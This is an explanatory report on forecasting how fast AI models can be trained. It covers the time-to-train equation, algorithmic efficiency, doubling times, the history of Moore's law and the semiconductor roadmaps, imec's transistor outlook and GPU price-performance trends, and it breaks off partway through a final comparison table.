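# Forecasting faster AI training from hardware and algorithmic trends

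## What a forecast of faster AI training is made of

Training an AI model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it that turn an input into an output, until the output is good enough. For a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, this can take weeks on thousands of specialised chips. Training a model of a given quality gets faster from year to year because manufacturers improve the chips, developers use more of them at once, and researchers find algorithms and data that give the same result with less arithmetic. Each of these trends has kept a roughly steady pace for long stretches, so forecasters measure that pace and project it forward. Chip engineers were already forecasting this way in 1965.

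### The time-to-train equation

Four quantities settle how long a training run lasts. Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers that the run performs; one such operation is a FLOP. N is the number of accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. P is the peak speed of one accelerator in FLOP per second, the figure on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation, U, is the share of that peak which a real run achieves. Time-to-train, T, is the clock time a given system needs to train a given model to a set quality:

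T = C / (N × P × U)

A cluster of 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, delivers 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation. At that rate, training a model that needs 10^25 FLOP takes 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, which would take the same cluster 55 days. The largest training run known to the research organisation Epoch AI in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP and would take the cluster about two years.

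| Change to the example | Time-to-train |
|---|---|
| None | 14.5 days |
| 40,000 chips instead of 20,000 | 7.2 days |
| Chips with twice the peak speed | 7.2 days |
| Half the training compute | 7.2 days |
| Utilisation of 50% instead of 40% | 11.6 days |
| All four changes together | 1.4 days |

Doubling the number of chips in a cluster and doubling the speed of each chip both halve training time. Doubling the number of chips leaves the total at about 417 million GPU-minutes (GPUs multiplied by minutes of training), whereas doubling their speed, or halving the compute required, cuts that total in half. A shorter training time is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the system. This problem recurs with results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that times how long different systems take to train a fixed model to a fixed quality.

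A real training run shows where the equation is inaccurate. The AI company Reflection trained its language model Beam on 6,144 Nvidia GPUs, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives enough detail to apply the equation. The standard rule for compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the word fragments the model reads. Epoch AI explains in *Estimation* that the six is the sum of about two FLOP per parameter to run a token through the network and about four for the backward pass, which works out the corrections. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and read 23.8 trillion tokens, which makes 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second per GPU and an average utilisation of 18%, the run should have lasted 15.5 days.

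The training run lasted 21.9 days rather than 15.5. Crashes and restarts explain most of the difference, since only 77% of the clock time went into steps that survived in the finished model, and 15.5 divided by 0.77 is 20.2 days. Reflection also reports 1.7 days in which the cluster did other work. Adding these gives exactly 21.9, but the 77% already allows for such events, so the exact match is probably partly luck.

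This is more a consistency check than a forecast, because Reflection calculated the 18% utilisation from the speed it observed. Anyone predicting the run beforehand would have had to guess the utilisation. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large distributed runs at 30–50%, and a guess of 40% gives 7 days for Beam, a third of the actual time. *EngGPT2* (2026) also reports low utilisation, averaging about 21%, for another language model trained on older GPUs. Utilisation is low because chips wait for data from memory, which has sped up less than arithmetic has, and large clusters lose time passing results across the network. In *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, Epoch AI recommends assuming 30% for large language models when no better estimate is available.

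P also depends on the number format, meaning how many bits represent each number in training (32, 16, 8 or 4), because fewer bits allow the same chip to do more operations per second. Peak speed and utilisation have to refer to the same format. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), for instance, measures utilisation in 4-bit training against the chip's 16-bit peak, so the figure can exceed 100%. That definition is fine in itself, but a forecaster who combined that utilisation with the chip's 4-bit peak would get a training time that is far too short.

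### Algorithmic efficiency

C depends on how good the training method is, so it isn't listed on a data sheet. A method has higher algorithmic efficiency if it needs less training compute to reach a fixed level of performance. If an old method needs 10^25 FLOP to reach some score and a new one needs 5 × 10^24, efficiency has doubled, and training takes half as long on the same hardware.

Reflection's engineers used an exact version of this to decide which changes to adopt. They trained a series of small models with their existing method and fitted a curve, L = aC^b + c, where L is the model's prediction error on held-out text and a, b and c are constants (b is negative, so error falls as compute rises). When a modified method reached an error L with compute C, they read off the curve how much compute the existing method would have needed to get there, and divided:

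compute efficiency = (1/C) × ((L − c)/a)^(1/b)

A value of 1.2 means that the existing method would have needed 20% more compute. They treated differences under 5% as noise.

Outsiders can rarely make such a clean comparison, because models released in different years differ in their training data as well as their algorithms, and most published measurements combine the two. One Epoch AI essay's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year. Its 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold, which fairly reflects how uncertain this term is.

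### Doubling times, and why gains multiply

Forecasters usually quote growth rates as doubling times and rates of decline as halving times. A quantity that doubles every h months grows by a factor of 2^(12/h) a year, because a year contains 12/h periods of h months.

| Doubling time | Growth in 1 year | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41× | 5.7× | 32× |
| 16 months | 1.68× | 13× | 181× |
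| 8 months | 2.83× | 181× | 32,768× |

The doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026 update) reports that the training compute of frontier language models grows 5× a year, which is a doubling every 5.2 months. It also reports that AI chip performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year, which is a doubling every 1.7 years.

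Independent gains multiply because the terms of the equation do. Suppose chip speed doubles every 24 months, cluster size doubles every 16, and the compute needed halves every 8. Training then gets 1.41 × 1.68 × 2.83 = 6.7 times faster each year. It is often easier to add the doublings (0.5 + 0.75 + 1.5 = 2.75 a year), which means T halves every 4.4 months. Adding the percentage gains instead would give a factor of 3.9 a year, and after five years the forecast speedup would be too low by a factor of about 15.

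The forecast depends on these factors being independent. When Meta went from 8,192 GPUs to 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B, utilisation fell from 43% to 41%, so twice the chips gave about 1.9 times the speed, which is a small correction. Scale-dependent improvements, changes in method that save a larger share of compute in larger runs, are a more serious problem. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had a 6.3-fold advantage over the older LSTM design at 10^15 FLOP and a 26-fold advantage at 3 × 10^16. A rate of algorithmic progress measured while training runs were growing quickly may therefore overstate the gain for a model whose size stays the same.

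Developers have mostly used their gains to train bigger models, not to shorten training runs. Epoch AI estimates that, among leading models since 2018, chip speed grew 1.41× a year, the number of chips 1.69×, and training time 1.53×. Those factors multiply to 3.6× a year, against 4.2× for training compute measured directly. The shortfall comes from gaps in the data, since the product grows 4.3× a year for models where all three factors are on record. "Faster training" means that a fixed model takes less time to train, so each new flagship can still take longer than the last.

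### Transistors, chip speed and training speed

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Moore's original paper, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), described a yearly doubling in the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest to produce. Putting more components on a chip spread the packaging cost across them, but past a certain number, too many chips came out faulty. The cheapest number was about 50 in 1965, and Moore expected it to keep doubling yearly for ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. The two-year figure comes from Moore's later speech, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975).

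Dennard scaling, described by Robert Dennard in 1974, is the rule that smaller transistors run faster at constant power per area if voltages shrink along with dimensions. If both shrink to 0.7 of their former values, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, and each switches about 1.4 times as fast. The energy of one switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls to 0.7^3, or about a third, which keeps power per area about the same. In 2005, Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explained in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* why this was ending. The current that leaks through a transistor when it is off rises exponentially as its threshold voltage falls. Designers could not lower the threshold any further, so supply voltages nearly stopped falling too, and power became the main constraint on chip design.

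While Dennard scaling lasted, people could treat more transistors and faster chips as roughly the same thing. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, note that people often simplify Moore's law to a doubling of computing performance. But a transistor count measures only how much circuitry a chip holds. Speed also depends on the clock rate, how much of the circuitry does useful arithmetic, and the number format. Training speed depends further on the number of chips, their utilisation and the algorithm, which have little to do with transistors. In Sevilla and colleagues' data, training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010, close to the pace of Moore's law, and roughly every six months after that, without a matching acceleration in transistor counts.

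### Extrapolations, roadmaps and component models

An extrapolation extends a past rate of change into the future, as Moore's 1965 forecast did. It is attractive because it needs very little theory, but it doesn't show when whatever drove the trend is about to run out.

A roadmap is a dated table of technical targets agreed by an industry. The 2001 semiconductor roadmap, for example, set out clock speeds and transistor sizes many years ahead. A roadmap is partly a plan, because companies buy equipment and schedule research to meet its targets, which helps make them come true. Its success is therefore weaker evidence that the technology was predictable than an equally accurate guess by an outsider would be.

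A component model forecasts the parts separately and multiplies them. Moore's 1975 speech, an early example, split the roughly 65,000-fold growth in components since 1959 into a factor of 20 from larger chips, 32 from finer lines, and about 100 from "cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the chip's area. Moore saw no obstacle to larger chips or finer lines but thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines alone had produced a doubling about every 21 months, so he forecast slower growth. The total had doubled every year, so a forecast based only on the total would not have predicted the slowdown.

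Epoch AI used the same approach to estimate when training runs will stop getting longer. Their length has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, but waiting gives a developer better chips and algorithms, so beyond some length a shorter run that starts later would achieve more. Epoch AI assumed that algorithms improve 3× a year and chip price-performance (computing speed per dollar) improves 1.35×, for a combined continuous growth rate of ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 per year. A run that lasts L years and ends on a fixed date uses technology from L years earlier, which is worse by a factor of e^(1.40L), so what the run achieves is proportional to L × e^(−1.40L). This peaks at L = 1/1.40 years, or 8.6 months. If the trend continues, runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

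Such a model is useful because a critic can dispute one part of it and recalculate the result. If algorithmic progress is 2× a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the best length for a training run becomes 12 months. However, errors in the parts multiply just as the gains do, and any mistake about whether the parts are independent also affects the result.

### When a forecast has held

Checking any of these forecasts requires a fixed quantity, a date and a tolerance for error. Moore's 1965 projection gave the number of components per chip at minimum cost in 1975 but no tolerance, so whether it came true depends on the tolerance chosen. According to the Computer History Museum's article *1965*, Moore considered the projection realised. *Better, Cheaper Chips*, in the Los Angeles Times, counted nine doublings in the ten years, where Moore had forecast ten. That outcome can be described as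 half the forecast number of components, a delay of about a year, or growth by a factor of 1.87 a year instead of 2. A forecaster who chooses among such descriptions afterwards can nearly always find a flattering one.

The quantity being forecast can also change. "Moore's law" has at various times meant the number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each component, the number of transistors on a chip, and the speed of computers. Evidence that one of these kept doubling does not show that a forecast about another was right.

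The tolerance also cannot be tighter than the measurements. Epoch AI labels an estimate of a model's training compute "confident" when its 90% interval is a factor of three either way. With compute growing 5× a year, a factor of three is about eight months of growth, so one such estimate is not enough to tell whether a forecast was on time or half a year late.

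## Semiconductor roadmaps: clock speeds, transistor sizes and the predicted end of scaling

Since 1992, the chip industry has published technology forecasts for up to 15 years ahead, including line widths, voltages and clock rates. The 2001 edition ran to 2016. Its forecast for the number of transistors on a very large chip that year was within 10% of the count on a real chip, but its forecast clock rate was about seven times too high. The same group of experts made both forecasts, using the same assumptions about how far transistors would shrink.

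### How the industry wrote its roadmap

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, coordinated the first roadmap in 1992 and new editions in 1994 and 1997. Trade associations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). According to ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001), 839 experts volunteered for that edition. Just over half worked for chipmakers, and most of the others came from equipment suppliers, universities and research institutes. They formed twelve working groups on subjects such as chip design, testing and lithography (printing circuit patterns onto silicon), and delegates from the five regions met three times that year.

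A central committee drew up the headline tables first, and each working group derived detailed requirements from them. If the committee brought a line width forward by a year, the requirements that depended on it moved forward too. The headline figures were partly business goals. The committee assumed that the cost of a transistor would keep falling by about 25% a year, because market growth depended on it, and wanted the tables to offset the engineers' tendency to be conservative. The working groups then had to identify the inventions needed to continue the trend.

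The tables coloured each figure white if manufacturers had a solution and were already optimising it, yellow if they knew of one, and red if nobody knew how to manufacture it. Engineers called a red entry a "red brick", and used "Red Brick Wall" for a point where red entries threatened to block further progress. The ITRS explained that red covered both figures the industry would eventually reach, perhaps late, and figures it would never reach, but the tables did not distinguish between them. The ITRS warned that it would be "a serious mistake" to treat every figure as certain whatever its colour. But its foreword presents the document as a prediction of the industry's main trends, so readers had some reason to take it for a forecast.

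The figures were useful even where they were guesses. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, light-sensitive chemicals, measuring instruments and design software, all from different companies and all at about the same time. A shared date reduces the risk that a supplier will spend years on a machine that arrives before everything else is ready. Government agencies and industry consortia also based their research funding priorities on the roadmap, according to *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, a 2013 account by Kahng, a computer scientist who had worked on the roadmaps for more than 17 years.

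Chipmakers tried to beat the roadmap's dates. The 1994 edition assumed that line widths would shrink to 0.7 of their former size every three years, but from 1995 to 2001 the industry did this every two years. *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Allan, Edenfeld, Joyner and colleagues, 2002) moved another date 11 years earlier. The 1999 edition had expected the wiring on processors to become as fine as the wiring on memory chips in 2015, and the 2001 edition changed this to 2004. Publishing a target can help it come true, but it can also make the target wrong by prompting companies to beat it.

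### A 29 GHz processor by 2016

A processor's clock rate is the number of steps it performs per second. If nothing else about a chip changes, doubling the clock rate doubles its peak speed, so clock rate was the roadmap figure that mattered most to anyone forecasting computing speed. Allan and colleagues listed it in the same table as the supply voltage and the power that a high-performance chip could use.

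| Year | Clock rate | Supply voltage | Permitted power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1,684 MHz | 1.1 V | 130 W |
| 2004 | 3,990 MHz | 1.0 V | 160 W |
| 2007 | 6,739 MHz | 0.7 V | 190 W |
| 2010 | 11,511 MHz | 0.6 V | 218 W |
| 2013 | 19,348 MHz | 0.5 V | 251 W |
| 2016 | 28,751 MHz | 0.4 V | 288 W |

The forecast is a 17-fold increase in 15 years, or about 21% a year on average, with growth of 32% a year until 2005 and 17% a year after that.

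The forecast was good for about three years. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in late 2004, close to the figure for that year. After that, clock rates hardly moved. Intel's Core i7-6700K, among the fastest desktop processors on sale in 2016, ran at 4.0 GHz, about a seventh of the forecast, with short bursts at 4.2 GHz. Nvidia's P100, a leading chip for AI training that year, ran at about 1.5 GHz, below the roadmap's figure for 2001. The ITRS's successor, IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2020 Update More Moore* (2020), put the clock rate of processors at 3.1 GHz in 2020.

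### Why the ITRS cut its clock forecast three times

The signal in a processor has to pass through a chain of logic gates during each step, and the step cannot end before the signal has arrived. Engineers measure the chain in gate delays, where one gate delay is the time that a simple gate takes to switch when it drives four copies of itself. The clock rate follows from two numbers:

clock rate = 1 / (gate delays per step × length of one gate delay)

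Until 2000 the ITRS assumed that clock rates would double with each generation of chips, or grow 41% a year with a new generation every two years. Faster transistors supplied a factor of about 1.4, and pipelining supplied the other 1.4. Pipelining splits the work on each instruction into more and shorter stages, with fewer gates in each. Processors had about 32 gate delays per stage in the 180 nm generation and about 25 in the next, at 130 nm.

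Pipelines could not keep getting deeper for long. Every stage needs a register to hold its result, and a typical register uses two or three gate delays. A clean clock pulse needs at least six to eight gate delays. Kahng puts the basic limit at about 12 gate delays for a stage to do useful work. The ITRS recognised this in 2001 and projected that once pipelines reached the limit, clock rates would rise only as fast as transistor speeds, at 17% a year. This was the first of the three cuts, and the 2001 table already includes it.

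The remaining factor was the length of a gate delay. In 2001 a step lasted 594 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) and passed through 25 gates in a row, so each gate had about 24 picoseconds to switch. At the forecast speed of 28,751 MHz, a step would last 35 picoseconds and pass through 12 gates, leaving 2.9 picoseconds for each. The forecast therefore depended on transistors becoming eight times faster.

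A transistor's switching time is roughly its capacitance times the supply voltage, divided by the current it can deliver. Shrinking the transistor reduces the capacitance. Lowering the supply voltage saves power but also reduces the current, unless the threshold voltage at which the transistor turns on also falls. By the mid-2000s, leakage prevented further cuts to the threshold voltage, so Dennard scaling ended and supply voltages levelled off.

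A chip's switching power is proportional to the capacitance it switches, times the voltage squared, times the clock rate. The table projected that from 2001 to 2016 the clock rate would rise 17-fold and the square of the voltage would fall to 13% of its old value. If total capacitance stayed the same, these changes would multiply switching power by 2.3, close to the projected 2.2-fold rise in permitted power. The match depends on the voltage falling to 0.4 V. If the voltage stayed at 1.1 V, the same chip would use about 2,200 W.

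The chip's total capacitance would also change, because the 2001 edition forecast 32 times as many transistors on a high-performance processor of the same size. If each transistor's capacitance fell to about a seventh, in line with its dimensions, the total would still grow between four and five times. By this rough estimate, the chip would exceed its permitted power by about the same factor, even at 0.4 V and before counting leakage.

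Allan and colleagues, who worked on the roadmap, warned in January 2002 that the forecast clock rates required leaky transistors, and that processors built from them with existing techniques would exceed the power limits of their packages more than 25-fold by the end of the roadmap. Editions up to 2005 mentioned heat as a reason to avoid very deep pipelines, but the clock forecast did not include a limit on total power until 2007, when the Design working group added one to its clock model. The limit was 130 W per chip, compared with the 190 W that the 2001 table had allowed for 2007. With this cap, the group cut its forecast growth in clock rates to 8% a year.

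Leakage caused the third cut. Slower clocks had allowed the transistor group to lower its own goal for annual improvement from 17% to 13%, which made leakage easier to control. Between 2009 and 2011, the group found that even 13% was too fast to stay within the limits on leakage. Kahng's 2013 account gives 4% a year as the likely growth of clock rates from then on, with transistors improving by 8% a year.

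Even the revised figures were too high. The 2007 edition started from 4.7 GHz and projected growth of 8% a year, which gives 9.4 GHz in 2016, more than twice the speed of the chips then on sale. According to Kahng, clock rates were already flattening in 2007, but the group felt that a forecast of no growth would stall innovations in transistors and circuits that other products needed. To hold power constant at 8% growth, it had to assume that the share of the chip's circuits switching at any moment would fall by 5% a year, an assumption Kahng calls "magic".

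The 8% figure of 2007 can reasonably be defended as a target rather than a prediction. That defence is weaker for the 29 GHz in the 2001 edition, which was a poor target as well as a poor prediction because it steered research towards chips that nobody could have cooled. According to Allan and colleagues, engineers had read the clock trend as a requirement for how fast transistors should switch, and this led them towards designs with heavy leakage and extremely thin insulating layers.

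The last edition of the ITRS, dated 2015, came out in 2016, and IEEE continued the work as the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS). Gargini (2025), in *IRDS Industry Cooperation Update*, describes the IRDS as "a set of predictions" and expects companies developing products to use the first five years and researchers to use years 10 to 15. The 2020 IRDS separates targets from predictions more clearly than the ITRS did. The target is for clock frequency to increase by at least 15% with each generation, but the predicted clock rates rise from 3.1 GHz in 2020 to 3.5 GHz in 2025 and then fall to 2.9 GHz by 2034, mainly because thinner wires have more resistance and low supply voltages leave transistors little drive. The predictions are the right numbers to use in a forecast, but the 2001 edition of the ITRS had only one set of numbers.

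### Other 2001 forecasts for 2016

| Quantity | Forecast for 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Half-pitch of the wiring | 22 nm | 20 nm in the "7 nm" generation, from 2018 |
| Gate length | 9 nm | About 34 nm in phones sold in 2016 |
| Wafer diameter | 450 mm | Still 300 mm in 2026 |
| Transistors on the largest printable chip | 16.3 billion | 15.3 billion on Nvidia's P100 |
| Clock rate | 28.8 GHz | About 4 GHz |

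The 2001 edition named each generation by its half-pitch, which is half the distance from one wire to the next. Bits&Chips' *Imec's new roadmap extends to the angstrom age* gives a wire spacing of 40 nm for the generation the industry calls 7 nm, so its half-pitch is 20 nm. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began making such chips in volume in 2018, so processors passed the 22 nm half-pitch no more than about two years late.

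This comparison only works with measured dimensions. By 2016 the names of chip generations no longer matched any length on the chip. An article on SemiWiki, an industry website, described phones with "16 nm or 14 nm" technology whose transistor gates were about 34 nm long. Intel was selling "22 nm" chips in 2012, so checking the roadmap by name would suggest that the industry had beaten the forecast by four years, although the wires on those chips were much further apart than a 22 nm half-pitch implies.

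The gate is the electrode that switches a transistor on and off, and its length is the distance current travels through the channel beneath it. The gate length forecast of 9 nm was wrong by a factor of nearly four. If a gate is too short, it can't fully stop the current, so the transistor leaks even when it is off. The minimum length depends on how much of the channel the gate surrounds. SemiWiki's *Standard Cell Scaling* gives practical minimums of about 30 nm for a flat transistor, where the gate sits on top; 16 nm for a FinFET, where it covers three sides of a thin upright fin; and 13 nm for a nanosheet transistor, where it covers all four sides.

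A 9 nm gate is physically possible. Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* describes nanosheet research transistors from 2024 that performed well with 6 nm gates. But in 2020, IEEE expected gate lengths in production to level off at about 12 nm. The ITRS had already written in 2001 that 9 nm channels challenged even the most optimistic projections for this kind of transistor.

The roadmap's misses on gate length and clock rate are related. The 2001 edition treated gate length as the main source of a processor's speed, so the transistors behind its 29 GHz forecast were expected to be fast largely because their gates would be very short. Counting the two as separate misses would make the roadmap look worse than it was.

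The 2001 edition forecast that the largest chip a lithography machine could print in 2016 would measure 572 square millimetres and hold 16.3 billion transistors. The P100 held 15.3 billion on 610 square millimetres, so its density was about 12% below the forecast. The comparison favours the forecast because the P100 is a GPU, and a GPU's rows of identical arithmetic units pack more tightly than the varied logic of a general-purpose processor. Still, this is a remarkably small error for a 15-year forecast.

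A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once, and a 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm one. The ITRS thought manufacturers would need the larger size from about 2013 to keep costs falling, but no chipmaker moved production to it. One likely reason is that changing the wafer size means redesigning nearly every machine in the factory, and fewer customers were left to pay for that. SemiWiki counts 19 companies developing leading-edge factories in 2001 and four in 2016.

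The forecasts that held depended mostly on lithography, the printing of finer patterns, which the roadmap coordinated best. They also had a margin for error. Line widths had recently been shrinking on a two-year cycle, but the 2001 ITRS assumed a return to a three-year cycle, with transistor counts also doubling every three years. It forecast a 32-fold increase in transistor counts from 2001 to 2016, whereas doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given 181-fold. The clock forecast had no such margin and required gate length, voltage, leakage and power all to stay on course, so it failed when voltage stopped falling.

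Instead of raising clock rates, designers could also use the extra transistors for more processor cores or for hardware specialized for particular tasks. Allan and colleagues expected this in 2002, when they wrote that hardware wired for one function could be up to four orders of magnitude more power-efficient than a general-purpose processor. GPUs were a compromise between the two, with thousands of simple arithmetic units running at a modest clock rate, so AI chips kept getting faster after clock rates had stalled. A forecaster in 2001 who multiplied the projected clock rate by the projected number of transistors would have been about right on transistors but badly wrong on clock rate.

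### Forecasts that scaling would stop

The same roadmaps contain several warnings that transistors would soon stop shrinking.

| Year of forecast | What was to stop | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Scaling beyond a half-pitch of 100 nm, without breakthroughs | By 2005 |
| 2001 | The same | As early as 2003 |
| 2015 | The shrinking of gate length, at about 10 nm | 2021 |
| 2017 | The shrinking of gate pitch, at 24 nm | About 2024 |
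| 2020 | The shrinking of gate pitch, at 38 nm | 2028 to 2031 |
| 2026 | The shrinking of gate pitch, at 42 nm | About 2030 |

The first two rows concern the Red Brick Wall, the point at which the industry lacked solutions for further scaling. The 1999 edition put it at the 100 nm generation, and the 2001 edition moved it two years earlier because progress had sped up. One of the main problems was the insulating layer under the gate, which at less than 2 nm thick let current leak through by tunnelling. A material with a higher dielectric constant gives the same capacitance with a thicker layer, and the ITRS projected that low-power chips might need one by about 2005. Intel brought chips with such a material to market in 2007. The ITRS also listed new transistor shapes, such as the FinFET, for about 2007, and Intel sold its first FinFET chips in 2012.

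The industry got past the Red Brick Wall with solutions that the ITRS had already named, although they arrived two to five years later than it had suggested. The wall was a very good warning about which problems needed work. Density kept growing, so it was wrong as a forecast that growth would stop, though the ITRS had written only that the wall "could" block scaling. Clock rates did stop rising at almost exactly the time of the supposed wall, in large part because of leakage. Transistors kept shrinking after that, but with little gain in speed.

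The 2015 edition forecast that gate lengths would stop shrinking in 2021, at about 10 nm, because further shrinking would be possible but no longer worth the money. SemiWiki points out that the 2013 edition, only two years earlier, was much more optimistic. Even the 2015 forecast was too optimistic about gate length, since the FinFETs in production in 2021 had a practical limit of about 16 nm. As a forecast of density, however, it would have been too pessimistic, because manufacturers kept fitting more transistors into the same area by bringing wires and contacts closer together and redesigning the blocks of circuitry around them.

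Gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next, largely sets the width of a logic circuit. *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* (Merritt, 2017) reported on a white paper from the new IRDS, which argued that the usual shrinking of gate pitch, wire spacing and circuit height would keep reducing costs until 2024. After that, there would be no room for the electrical contacts between gates, and gate pitch would stop at 24 nm. The 2020 edition of the IRDS repeats this argument almost word for word, but puts the limit at 38 nm and the date between 2028 and 2031.

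The 2017 limit of 24 nm for the gate pitch was clearly far too small, even allowing for rounding in the figures. As SemiWiki explains, the gate pitch is the sum of the gate length, the width of one contact and two insulating spacers that separate the contact from the gates. The 2017 figures of 12 nm for the gate and 11 nm for the contact left 1 nm for both spacers, or half a nanometre each, which is the thickness of two or three atoms. The 2020 figures are 12 nm for the gate, 14 nm for the contact and 38 nm for the pitch, which leaves 6 nm for each spacer.

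Real chips never came near the gate pitch the white paper forecast. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* gives a gate pitch of 45 nm for TSMC's N3 process, which entered production in 2023, and 50 nm for Intel's newer 18A. The white paper was therefore right that gate pitch was nearing a limit, but shrinking slowed at about twice the forecast size.

Across the three gate-pitch forecasts, the predicted end of scaling moves later, while the pitch at which it ends grows from 24 to 38 to 42 nm. The pessimists were wrong about the date each time, but progress on gate pitch has been slower than even they expected. Other ways of raising density have made up for part of the difference. Moore's 1975 analysis described a similar pattern, with one component running out while the others continued.

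### What imec now expects

The most detailed current roadmap comes from imec, a Belgian research institute that develops manufacturing processes with TSMC, Intel, Samsung and others. According to Tom's Hardware, the 2026 edition measures progress by the size of a standard cell, a small ready-made circuit that designers use to build chips. All cells in a library have the same height, and their widths are multiples of the gate pitch, so cell height times gate pitch is a fair guide to density.

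| Generation | Expected year | Gate pitch | Cell height | Pitch × height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | Current | 48 nm | 132 nm | 6,336 nm² |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 5,175 nm² |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 4,116 nm² |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 3,360 nm² |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2,688 nm² |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 1,950 nm² |

Gate pitch stays at 42 nm for three generations, and nearly all of the improvement in logic density comes from shorter cells. Between 2028 and 2038, density grows by a factor of 2.65 (1.15 from gate pitch times 2.3 from cell height), so it doubles about every seven years. At the traditional pace of Moore's law, it would grow 32-fold in the same decade. The calculation leaves out gains from stacking whole chips, which imec also expects, but it implies that smaller transistors alone will contribute much less to faster AI chips than they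 used to.

Cells can become this short partly because of the complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET. Logic circuits need both n-type and p-type transistors, which today sit side by side. A CFET stacks one on top of the other. Wang (2026), in *Samsung pushes vertical transistor design as chip scaling hits limits*, reports a research version from Samsung with a gate pitch of 42 nm, the same value at which imec's roadmap levels off. IBM presented a stacked design in June 2026, and according to Chen (2026), in *IBM breaks sub-1nm barrier with 3D nanostack transistor platform*, the company thinks it allows at least another decade of scaling. Stacking also makes chips harder to cool. IEEE calculated in 2020 that a chip held to constant power density would average only 0.8 GHz by 2034.

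There are good reasons to expect these dates to slip. The earlier imec roadmap described by Bits&Chips had the industry reaching a 0.2 nm generation in 2036, whereas the current one reaches only 0.3 nm in 2038. Samavedam's *Innovations to Enable Future Logic* showed gate pitches of 36 to 40 nm from the A7 generation onwards, where imec now expects 42 nm. The mid-2026 roadmap made the CFET the leading candidate for A7, in 2033. But in November 2026 imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, put its commercial use at 2036, according to *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 快科技. The report adds that no manufacturer has announced a date for mass production.

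A three-year delay to the CFET does not necessarily delay density improvements by three years. Engineers also measure cell height in tracks, the number of parallel wires that fit across a cell, and imec's plan needs 4.5 tracks for A7, 4 for A5 and 3 for A3. According to SemiWiki, side-by-side nanosheet transistors can reach 4 to 4.33 tracks if an insulating wall separates the n-type and p-type transistors. A7 is therefore possible without stacking, and A5 is barely possible. Only the last step, to 3 tracks in 2038, clearly depends on the CFET.

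## AI chips: performance per dollar and per watt

Transistors are shrinking more slowly than they used to, but AI chips are still getting faster, and a dollar still buys more computing speed each year. In 2022, Epoch AI estimated that GPU performance per dollar doubles about every two and a half years. Forecasts that extended that trend would have been much too high for mid-2024 and slightly too low for the end of 2025.

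### The trends measured in 2022 and 2023

Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* estimates that GPU performance per dollar doubles about every 2.5 years. For 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI divided each chip's peak 32-bit speed by its price and fitted an exponential trend. The doubling time was 2.46 years for all the GPUs, 2.07 years for 26 models commonly used in AI research, and 2.95 years for the best-value GPU of each month. Epoch AI suspected that the faster rate for AI research partly reflected laboratories spending more on top GPUs, rather than faster improvement in the hardware itself.

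Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covers 47 accelerators used in notable AI experiments. Their peak 32-bit speed doubled every 2.3 years, speed per dollar every 2.1 years and speed per watt every 3.0 years. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its main memory, doubled only about every four years.

The longer chips' arithmetic speed grows faster than their memory bandwidth, the more the gap matters. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives a bandwidth of 732 GB per second for Nvidia's 2016 P100, so that chip could do about 29 16-bit operations for each byte it read. The 2022 H100 could do about 300. A calculation that needs fewer operations per byte than the chip can do leaves part of the chip idle, and peak speed per dollar then overstates the performance the buyer gets.

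### What a dollar has bought since 2023

Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. It weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it each quarter, so a new chip counts only once people buy it. It measures performance as peak operations per second times the number of bits in each number, so a chip that runs twice as fast with half the bits gets the same score.

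The table compares the 2022 trends with the quarterly data. It shows how much performance per dollar would have grown from the first quarter of 2023 under each doubling time, and how much it actually grew.

| Trend | To mid-2024 | To end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-value GPUs (2.95 years) | 1.3× | 1.9× |
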